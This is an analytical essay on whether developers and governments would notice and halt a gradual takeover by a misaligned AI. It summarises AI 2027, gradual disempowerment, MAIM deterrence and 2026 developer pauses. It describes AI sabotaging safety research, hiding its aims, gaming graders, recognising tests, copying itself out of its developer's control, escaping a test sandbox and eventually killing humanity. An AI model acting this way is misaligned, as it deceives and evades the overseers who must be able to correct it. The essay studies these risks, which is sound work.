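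Epoch's database covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in early December, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Smaller sites are easy to miss, and some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside. Analysts often don't know who uses a site they have measured. Colossus 1, for example, belongs to SpaceXAI, but Epoch lists Anthropic as its user.

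Outsiders can check these estimates against the supply of chips. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, to have 11 times as much of it as China's Huawei in 2028. Nvidia should also get about nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, so Huawei's output would be about 1 per cent of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the company's site in Inner Mongolia has as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 7 per cent of Colossus 2's.

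A data centre as large as the leading ones would therefore be hard to hide. But a misaligned AI may not need a secret one, because it could run in its developer's own buildings, on chips the developer bought openly.

### Robots, research and authority

Robots are easy to count in principle, because the factories that make them need land, parts and customers. But counting them reveals little about who controls them. A software update could put a million warehouse robots under a new system overnight, without any change visible by satellite.

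AI's share of AI research is much harder to see from outside. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, writes that researchers at the leading companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the work happens inside the companies. Even if they could, they still would not know how much of the research AI directs.

The public also learns about new systems late. In its summary, AI 2027 puts the delay at months and warns that it will matter more once AI does the research. At one point in the scenario, algorithms are improving ten times faster than they would without AI help. A three-month delay would then hide two and a half years of normal progress.

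The authority given to AI is partly public, since governments announce contracts and companies advertise what their products are allowed to do. It is harder to judge how much people defer to AI in daily practice. By mid-2028 in *AI 2027*, the leading AI still needs permission for major decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. A company could measure how often its managers overrule an AI, but a low rate might mean either that the advice is good or that the managers have stopped checking it.

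### Can anyone tell what an AI is aiming at?

Chinese planners knew what the islands in the Spratlys were for, even though foreign governments didn't. An AI developer may not know what goals its own model has. Developers write down principles and train a model to follow them, but they have no direct way to check whether the training worked. In a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a model fabricates less data as its training goes on, and its developers can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

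Researchers have caught some bad behaviour in real AI models. The scenario cites an OpenAI training run in which models cheated the grading system to get higher scores and were caught partly because they had written "let's hack" in their reasoning. A developer could lose this kind of evidence by adopting a design that reasons in numbers instead of words. The scenario assumes this happens in 2027 and states that its story would be much more optimistic if it did not.

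Developers learn less from a safety test when the model can recognise it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its model is misaligned. An aligned model would pass the test 99 per cent of the time, and a misaligned one that recognised the test would pass 95 per cent of the time. A pass would lower the chance of misalignment only to 19 per cent. If the test were well disguised and a misaligned model passed only 30 per cent of the time, a pass would lower it to 7 per cent. Making tests harder to recognise could therefore help much more than running many tests that the model can spot.

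### The robot buildup in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario with two endings, "slowdown" and "race", and is presented as one of many possible futures. The race ending is the fullest account of a gradual buildup by a misaligned AI, and it starts with a warning that people receive and discuss.

In September 2027 the fictional company OpenBrain relies on an AI called Agent-4 for most of its research. Tests by Agent-3, an older model, show that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its results on some safety research, which suggests that Agent-4 has been sabotaging the work. Tools that monitor Agent-4's internal activity also keep flagging thoughts about deception, though either sign could have an innocent explanation.

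In October someone leaks the evidence to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas and foreign governments demand a pause. A committee of company managers and officials then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, because the evidence is inconclusive and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the misalignment.

Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own aims. In November, China offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development, but the US president refuses because the United States is winning. By December, the economy is booming and Agent-5 is advising cabinet officials, generals and powerful members of Congress. The story describes December as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future.

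The robot buildup comes later, in 2028. Agent-5 persuades the US military that China's AI is designing terrifying weapons, and the Chinese systems make the same argument about the US in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones where they waive regulations and let AI plan the factories. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs move there for high salaries. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

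Other countries watch this with horror. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs propose a peace deal under which a new, jointly designed system will replace them both. The deal is a fraud, because the new system inherits both AIs' misaligned aims. More zones open around the world, partly because early investors have become so rich. People know that the machines could overpower them, but they grow more trusting with every week that passes without an attack. In mid-2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

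The growing trust is mistaken because a quiet week is little evidence that the AI means no harm. An AI that was waiting until it was sure to win would not attack either. People in the story also remember earlier warnings about AI disasters that never came, which makes them less willing to listen to new warnings.

The scenario depends on many assumptions, and its authors have already revised some of them. They said 2027 was their most likely year for very advanced AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025, an updated forecast moved the median date for AI that can do all of a top engineer's coding a year and a half later. They also think the later jumps in ability could come up to five times faster or slower than in the scenario.

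The physical part of the forecast has held up better. The scenario has AI using 38 gigawatts worldwide in 2026, and Epoch AI said this July that the real figure was in the tens of gigawatts. But this was the easy part to predict, since the scenario mostly extends existing trends up to that year. Getting it roughly right does little to confirm the scenario's account of what AI systems will want or how governments will behave.

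The politics are open to dispute too. Two changed votes on the committee would have produced a majority for stopping. In the slowdown ending, outside researchers join the project and the company returns to a design whose reasoning people can read. The researchers catch the misalignment as it emerges.

### How fast could robots and factories multiply?

An industrial explosion is rapid growth in which robots build factories that build more robots. The research group Forethought uses the term, and *AI 2027* basically agrees with its account. *AI 2027* adds that the world economy doubles about every 20 years, but a car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. A factory that made robots and machinery at that rate might be able to copy itself every year.

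Binder reaches a similar figure from data on what each American industry buys from the others. According to Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, which introduces an interview with him, he estimates that an economy could reproduce its own equipment about once a year if labour were free, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. He also thinks that competition makes it difficult for anyone to choose slower growth, and that a shortage of raw materials would not be a hard barrier.

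Someone who reposted the interview (Moorhouse, 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. The criticism is fair, because the calculation assumes free labour, meaning robots that can already do nearly every job, and leaves out the time engineers would need to develop them.

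Even with yearly doubling, the first few years might not look alarming. If a robot economy started at 1 per cent of the size of the human one, it would reach 8 per cent after three years, which to most people would look like a successful new industry. It would overtake the human economy less than four years later. If a government waited until robots made up a tenth of the economy, many jobs and investments would already depend on them, and it would have a little over three years before the robot economy overtook the human one.

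### Could people still cut off the supplies?

The best counterargument is that an AI would depend on human supply chains for years. It would need people to make chips, repair power stations and mine metals, and any of them could stop working. An AI that killed or openly threatened these people would soon lack spare parts. A LessWrong comment on Forethought's essay *The Industrial Explosion* proposes fast-breeding biological robots as a way to avoid complicated worldwide supply chains. This solution is very speculative, which suggests that the dependence would be hard to avoid.

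AI's dependence on people is a strong reason to doubt a sudden takeover soon. Truman used this kind of weakness against the French army in 1945, but he was willing to stop its supplies, and the US Army did not need anything comparable from the French.

In the *AI 2027* scenario, the AI is vulnerable at first. In December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup, but it waits because people might still be able to switch it off. For more than two years afterwards, people give it what it needs because they profit from doing so. They also come to depend on it. Officials feel that losing access would be as disabling as working without a laptop and as painful as losing a best friend.

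Kokotajlo and his co-authors place the point of no return about two and a half years before the takeover. At that point the zones and their robots do not yet exist, and people could still physically turn off the machines. But the officials who would have to give the order trust the AI's advice, and the AI controls much of the information they would use to decide. The most visible part of the buildup therefore starts after the last good chance to stop it, and anyone who waited to see robot factories before acting would be too late.

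The exact date is a judgement, and one could reasonably put it later, because officials sometimes turn against trusted advisers and a serious accident in 2028 might have frightened them into acting. The supply-chain argument would be much stronger if governments kept people able to run essential services without AI, because turning the AI off would then be less painful. Otherwise its dependence on humans matters less each year, even before it has replaced any human factories.

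### Losing control without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a buildup with no scheming AI. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Workers' wages account for around 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending for around 70 per cent. Governments have a reason to listen to citizens whose work pays for the state.

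If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work, companies and governments have a weaker incentive to serve people. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that does not. Young people have less reason to train for jobs that machines will soon do, which makes employers rely on machines even more. A state that taxes AI companies instead of workers can more easily ignore its citizens.

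People could try to protect themselves through politics, but companies that gain from automation can spend some of their profits on changing laws and public opinion. If they succeed, they will have more profits to spend this way. Kulveit and colleagues use this loop to explain why people might notice the change and still fail to stop it. They think people could end up unable to influence important decisions, or even to afford land and energy.

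Much of this would be visible in ordinary statistics. Economists already publish the share of national income that goes to workers, and a long fall would be hard to miss. But GDP could be growing quickly and people could be getting richer in absolute terms, so the statistics would also show good news. There would also be no single builder to threaten or bargain with, since each company would be lawfully choosing to buy a better product.

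Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios like this include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that would slow it down, such as opposition. He points out that people act on what they believe is coming. Customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to take control may organise against it long before it could. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause large social conflicts, which might redirect or reverse its development.

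This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth. It is less convincing as evidence that Kulveit and colleagues forgot about resistance, since they ask whether people would coordinate to stop the process and explain why they might fail. But they do not show that the pressure to automate would be stronger than the opposition to it, and Jedlička does not show the reverse. Some of the social forces he lists would help AI spread. People grow attached to technologies, and societies that have reorganised themselves around one find it hard to go back.

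## Do the reasons for inaction carry over from states to AI?

The governments that watched China's dredging and North Korea's reactors did not own the machinery or employ the engineers, and their courts could not order the work to stop. An AI buildup would have three main watchers, and only one, a rival government, would be in a similar position.

The developer controls the machines, sees its own test results and can end a training run the same day it decides to. If it stops, it loses sales and its lead over competitors. The developer's government can inspect the company and change the law, but it depends on the company for information and wants the jobs, taxes and military advantages that AI brings. A rival government relies on satellites, spies and published work for its information. It has no authority over the project, so it can only bargain, impose penalties or attack, and an attack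 could start a war.

The two historical cases suggested six explanations for inaction. The table judges how much force each would have for AI, compared with those cases.

| Reason for inaction | Developer | Its own government | Rival government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |
| Fear of retaliation | Much weaker at first | Much weaker at first | About equal |
| Unclear purpose | Stronger | Stronger | Mixed |
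| Several watchers | Stronger | Stronger | About equal |
| Competing interests | Much stronger | Stronger | Mostly weaker |
| Dulled attention | About equal | About equal | Weaker |

### Why AI should be easier to stop

Fear of retaliation did a lot to protect North Korea, which could shell Seoul even before it had nuclear weapons. An early AI system running in its developer's data centre has no comparable way to retaliate, and the developer can cut the power without crossing a border. A developer that caught its model sabotaging research early on could expect a shutdown to work and would lose mainly money, so by Maass's formula it should usually act.

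A government also has legal powers over a company that it lacks over a foreign state. It can demand documents, question staff under oath and prosecute managers who refuse. The inspectors at Yongbyon could stay only as long as North Korea let them.

These powers help only if there is a rule to enforce and a government willing to enforce it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller writes that the American government has limited influence over a powerful private sector. He expects companies to resist even the loss of efficiency from better protection against foreign attack. Shutting down a leading model would be a much larger sacrifice.

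Ownership may also matter less over time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes how an AI could copy itself to scattered data centres and fund itself by theft, as North Korea has done by stealing cryptocurrency. Its original owner could then no longer switch it off.

An AI system left in place could also become hard to stop. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare future AI to a power grid, which nobody can shut down without immense losses. If hospitals and banks came to depend on an AI, turning it off would hurt the public even if the system never threatened anyone. In the earlier ten-step example, stopping became harder because the builder fortified its gains, whereas with AI much of the difficulty would come from users' own dependence on it.

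### Small steps with no clear purpose

In the Spratlys, small steps explain the inaction only until the jump in scale at Fiery Cross. AI development may never include such an obvious jump. *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's analysis of whether states could deter dangerous AI projects, predicts that AI's contribution to AI research will grow smoothly. A developer could get very close to fully automated research without any one model clearly justifying a response. This could happen without a deliberate plan, because companies normally improve their products a little at a time.

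It is also hard to judge the size of an advance in AI when it happens. MIRI points out that developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and that further training and new tools can extend a finished model's abilities. A model that passed its tests in March may therefore be able to do more by June, whereas an artificial island stays about the same size once dredging ends.

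Unclear purpose is a bigger problem for the developer and its government than it was for the governments watching China, because nobody can reliably determine a model's aims. To act, a developer would have to give up a profitable product on suspicion alone.

It is hard to infer purpose from the equipment either. Negotiators offered North Korea light-water reactors, which are harder to use for weapons, but no type of data centre offers a similar safeguard because the same building suits both commercial and dangerous AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, write that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems recognisable, for example through separate hardware. That could help rival armies trust each other, but a misaligned system could just as easily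 run on civilian machines.

A rival government needs to know less about the AI's aims, because it may face a much stronger enemy if a foreign project succeeds and is also in danger if the project loses control of its AI. But it still has to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one.

### Watchers who profit from the buildup

Of the reasons for inaction, competing interests gain the most force when the watchers are an AI developer and its government. Washington earned nothing from China's runways, and its competing interests lay in other business with Beijing, such as a climate agreement. An AI developer sells the technology it is supposed to be watching, and its government taxes the sales and wants the technology for its armed forces.

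Competition between developers makes this worse. Any one of the three governments in the free-riding example could stop the buildup alone, but a single AI developer can only stop itself. If five companies were equally likely to build the first dangerous system, a company that stopped would remove at most a fifth of the danger, and less if its customers and researchers moved to the other four.

Miles Brundage, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, says that companies' decisions now shift the competitive balance within weeks or months, and warns that rivalry leads them to cut corners on safety. A company that paused for long could therefore lose its lead while competitors built much the same system.

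A government can order every company on its territory to stop at the same time, so that none loses to a domestic competitor, but it can't order companies abroad to stop. MIRI suggests that governments may let their companies press ahead because they fear that any interference would ruin their chance of winning. Brundage proposes common safety standards, with independent checks and penalties such as tariffs or trade embargoes for countries that break them. This would reduce the disadvantage of stopping, though the failed Spratly freeze shows how hard it is to get consent from the party that would give up the most.

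Rival governments have the opposite incentive, since they gain when a competitor slows down. They are therefore more likely to raise the alarm, but their warnings are also easier to ignore, because the country running the project will suspect them of wanting the lead for themselves.

### Slow decisions and trusted advice

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold overall, a decade of AI development would take a year. In 2015, the US government took about six months to go from considering a patrol near China's islands to sending one. With AI developing ten times as fast, a six-month delay would allow what is now five years of progress. A developer can decide much faster than that, so the speed of AI research is a bigger problem for governments than for developers.

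Fast change should be harder to get used to than gradual change. But the evidence that people tolerate gradual change is weak, and people inside a company that releases a better model every few months may come to see rapid progress as normal. Foreign intelligence agencies are less likely to lose interest. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it are already part of these agencies' job.

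AI could also influence the people who are supposed to judge it. North Korea could lie to inspectors, but it did not draft the reports that American officials read about it. An AI that a government used widely might draft the reports officials read about that AI, as in the *AI 2027* scenario.

James Fearon, who also devised the model of gradual concessions, discusses mass persuasion in a chapter for Kreps and colleagues. He thinks it fanciful that an AI could quickly persuade most people of one view. He expects AI to help people run influence campaigns that spread distrust and make collective action harder, which he says is already happening on social media. He is concerned with people who use AI, but the effect he describes would also help a misaligned system, because a government needs broad support to switch off something profitable but not to leave it running.

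### Can two cases give a probability?

A single reason can outweigh the others, so counting the entries in the table will not show whether people would stop a dangerous AI. If a developer can shut a system down safely and knows it should, the lack of retaliation might matter more than everything else, though it might not if stopping would bankrupt the company.

The historical record cannot supply the missing number either. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for forecasting from a few cases, estimates the chance of success on the next attempt as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *s* is the number of successes in *n* attempts. With no lasting success in two attempts to stop a buildup, it gives one in four. But the rule applies only if the cases weren't picked for their outcome and the next one is of the same kind, and these two cases stand out because the builders succeeded.

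Unlike the countries that watched China and North Korea, AI companies own the systems they are watching, sell them to customers and ask them for advice. The two cases disprove the claim that people always stop a danger they notice, but they can't show whether the chance of stopping a misaligned AI is closer to 10 or 90 per cent.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The closest match to the historical cases is a government watching a foreign AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such a government would act. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other. Under MAIM, states hold back because rivals would sabotage any attempt to gain outright dominance in AI.

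Their reasoning starts with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that had it alone might dominate everyone else, and a state that lost control of it might get everyone killed. Rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival, and they could sabotage the project, because spies and hackers can get into AI companies and large data centres are easy targets. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building it normally and could bring total spending to several hundred billion dollars. A state that understood this would expect to lose its project before finishing it, so it would have little reason to try.

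The proposed responses start with espionage and covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data. They escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and threats against targets unrelated to AI. Nearly all of these are preventive action, the highest level of response, which nobody took in the Spratlys.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three premises and estimates how likely each is, given the ones before it. For simplicity, he treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed.

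| Premise | Delaney's estimate | A reason for it | A reason against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the US has superintelligence | About 70% | China can probably track American progress, which would take months or years | Many influential people in China doubt that current methods lead to superintelligence |
| China then delays American AI by at least six months through attacks | About 60% | China could not rely on American promises once the US was dominant | Attacks on American soil could escalate, and there is no clear line |
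| The US backs down to avoid a world war | About 60% | American voters want to avoid nuclear war more than they want dominance | Hawks could present a settlement as weakness |

Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. If fear of escalation halved the second figure, the result would be about 13 per cent. But a threat so convincing that China never had to carry it out would not satisfy Delaney's second premise as he defines it, so his estimate may leave out the cases in which deterrence works best. Six months is a modest standard, since North Korea's freeze lasted eight years.

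### Could a rival tell when to act?

MAIM needs a line that rivals can recognise when a project reaches it. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest drawing it at an "intelligence recursion", in which many AIs design the next generation without people. MIRI objects that this is about as late as anyone could draw a line. A company might switch thousands of AIs from writing ordinary software to AI research with little outward sign.

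MIRI also finds the proposal circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to make states accept inspections, but a state can't credibly threaten sabotage over crossing a line if it needs those inspections to tell whether the line has been crossed.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold lists more problems of this kind. Chips and data centres are imperfect guides to progress because a better algorithm can reduce the need for both. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model built for much less than American companies were spending. AI development is also spread over many laboratories. And a state that spies on a rival to monitor its progress could use what it learns to overtake that rival.

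Arnold worries about attacks on harmless projects as well as failures to spot dangerous ones. The first mistake could easily happen. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one large AI project in 20 is dangerous, and that a rival's spies flag 90 per cent of the dangerous projects and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Only about a third of the flagged projects would be dangerous, so a government that attacked every flagged project would be wrong about twice as often as it was right.

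Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also say that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack, and nobody has tested that threshold by bringing down the American power grid. If a rival misreads the red line, a small act of sabotage can warn it before the conflict escalates.

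The power grid, like Scarborough Shoal, is weak evidence because nobody knows whether a rival would have attacked without the threat. Altman's record of land grabs, most of which targeted gray areas, supports the opposite conclusion. Small warnings are the stronger part of the reply because they would show a rival where the line is and that the watcher is willing to act. Trump's tweet about North Korea made neither clear.

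MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large amounts of computing power in one place. This suits outside monitoring, since outsiders can already measure data centres fairly well. But it would also block useful AI, and governments would have to give up its benefits before they had proof of danger. That would need far more political support than stopping one reckless project.

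### Would sabotage work?

MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a project. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI's analyst has also taken part in war games in which the American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other's AI and both kept advancing. War games are weak evidence, but the result is consistent with Kreps and Fuhrmann's study of real attacks, in which peacetime strikes delayed nuclear programmes only modestly.

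Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, is sceptical too. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and Delaney argued that retaliation would be less reliable than it is between nuclear powers and that attacks would be hard to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither reliable retaliation nor traceable attacks, because the saboteur's aim is to disable the project before it succeeds. They add that delay is useful in itself, and that a developer forced to protect its sites has less to spend on research.

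In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja compared this to America's efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison looks less encouraging now that a second war has followed and inspectors have lost track of the uranium. If sabotage drove AI work into hidden or hardened sites, rivals would lose sight of it in the same way. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat such hardening as confirmation that the other side was determined to dominate, but a country might also harden its sites because someone had attacked its data centres.

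### What makes a preventive attack more likely?

Mueller argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that an AI race leads to war only if it gives leaders a motive to attack and deterrence then fails. In his view, both conditions depend more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. He also thinks China might prefer to let the United States go first and copy the results, in which case sabotage would be counterproductive.

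Fearon thinks the motive to stop a rival's AI project is weaker than many people assume. A nuclear state could use submarines, mobile launchers or even smuggled bombs to strike back at a country with far better AI, so falling behind would not necessarily mean defeat. If leaders agree with him, they have less reason to sabotage a foreign project. But he says he has no considered view on AI systems that act for themselves. Nuclear weapons may not deter a system that has no cities to lose.

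*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that would tempt states to go to war over AI. The newsletter Import AI summarizes the paper as finding that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. The newsletter also describes a problem for anyone who advises governments, which is that warnings that might persuade a government to restrain its own developers could also persuade a rival to attack them.

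Some RAND researchers look for ways to make an attack less tempting. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to show how shared dangers, including misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry resilient enough that attacking it would not be worthwhile. This could reduce the risk of war without slowing American progress. But if the developer and its government failed to stop a misaligned system, spare data centres and backup power would also make it harder for anyone else to shut it down.

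## Have warning lines set in advance made AI developers stop?

A watcher who weighs each small step separately may let them all pass. A warning line is supposed to prevent this by having the watcher decide in advance when it will act and what it will do. Such lines have a mixed record between states. One probably helped at Scarborough Shoal and another pushed Kennedy to act over Cuba, but North Korea crossed several.

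An AI developer should find it easier than a government to act on a warning line, because it can stop without risking a war. Leading AI companies have published such lines since 2023. In 2026 OpenAI announced for the first time that one of its models had crossed a line at the highest level.

### What OpenAI promised in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four dangers: cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, persuasion, and models acting on their own. OpenAI would rate each model as low, medium, high or critical for each danger, with and without safeguards. It could release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

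The document includes a hypothetical case that resembles what happened later. In it, staff forecast that a model will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months, so OpenAI stops developing it until safeguards are in place and outside auditors have checked them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this version in April 2025 and changed several of the rules:

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
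|---|---|---|
| Critical level in cybersecurity | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in all software, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets | The same, except that flaws in "many" well-protected critical systems are enough |
| To keep developing a critical model | Safeguards must bring the risk down to high | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a critical standard |
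| To release it | Safeguards must bring the risk down to medium | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| If a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may relax its own, on certain conditions |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, and the board can overrule it | OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee |

The new definition was stricter because it made the critical level easier to reach, but the condition for release became vaguer. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI would have had to bring a critical model down by two levels, to a point where it mainly saved skilled attackers time. That version allowed OpenAI to try to do this by limiting access to trusted users. The 2025 version dropped the low and medium ratings, so OpenAI no longer had a named level to aim for. Its own leadership would judge whether it had reduced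 the risk "sufficiently".

Critics saw some of these problems early. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the first version but thought its critical thresholds were too high and that it relied on OpenAI not gaming its own measurements. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post about the second version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do if a model reached the critical thresholds. OpenAI wrote in that version, published in 2025, that it expected to update the rules before any model reached them.

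### Astra crosses the line

OpenAI first treated a model as high-risk in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the critical level for Astra, a model it was about to release. It had concluded this the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. Astra already existed by then, whereas the staff in the invented case had six months' notice.

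The possibility alone changed how OpenAI worked. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company began monitoring every use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security rules to the model. Much of the work on Astra stayed on hold until it met those rules.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was critical. In one test, the model had broken out of a well-protected web browser and run commands on the computer behind it. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduced Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most powerful cyber tools to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to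 Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI therefore announced at the same time that Astra had crossed the line and that it could go ahead. The company never held Astra back for lack of safeguards after publicly calling it critical.

The promised update was also late. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. The September announcement describes the safeguards OpenAI built for Astra, but it does not set the general standard for critical models that the 2025 rules called for.

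In OpenAI's defence, the framework was meant to make the company protect against critical models first, not to ban them. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development to put protections in place. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of test requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. In another test, OpenAI deliberately gave both models a chance to cheat on a very hard task by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra never did.

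These are large improvements, although the model still failed to refuse about one trick request in 12, leaving other safeguards to catch them. OpenAI also designed the tests, ran them and decided what result was good enough.

### What did make developers pause?

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Most of that year's interruptions followed these incidents.

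| What the company stopped | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: one stage of training for models meant for release | A break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early signs that Astra might be critical | Two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned run of that training | The same | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic: outside cyber tests and riskier training environments | The summer's incidents | Several weeks |
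| OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models | More incidents, in September | Not given |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' safety concerns | More than seven weeks by 18 November |
| Anthropic: first training stage of its next model | No incident, according to its chief executive | At least six weeks |

A published capability line contributed to only the first two stops, and OpenAI also cited the break-in. In its September account, OpenAI dates the two-week pause from the Hugging Face incident.

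The companies could act fast. OpenAI says that immediately after the break-in it stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access.

An incident is also easier to act on than a test score. The danger is no longer hypothetical, outsiders know about it, and the company has to explain what it is doing to prevent another one. The response to the Hugging Face incident is therefore some evidence that people will react to warning signs. But a developer that waits for an incident is relying on the first serious one being survivable, and a patient misaligned AI might not cause any smaller ones first.

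OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a company can keep to a standard it has set itself. In August OpenAI said it would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and on 28 September it halted the rollout. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, cites the model as an example of holding back a release to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI was worried about unauthorised behaviour, so it stopped the model under a standard for conduct rather than the capability line, which had not stopped the model's predecessor.

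Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had weakened its line before the incidents. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic described its summer stop in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up.

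Then on 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, quotes him as calling six weeks "substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said Anthropic could extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

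According to the same report, METR, a nonprofit that had reviewed Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay now sets back progress about as much as a 12-week delay would have in 2025.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, which gives no sign that investors punished the delay, though one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence. By contrast, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its autumn pause hurt it competitively and that it did not know whether other companies were applying comparable standards.

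The companies presented all six stops as their own decisions, and each could have resumed work at any time. Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

### What did governments do?

In June 2026, before the incidents became public, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Amodei wanted President Trump to go beyond his executive order on AI and require tests for dangerous abilities, including cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

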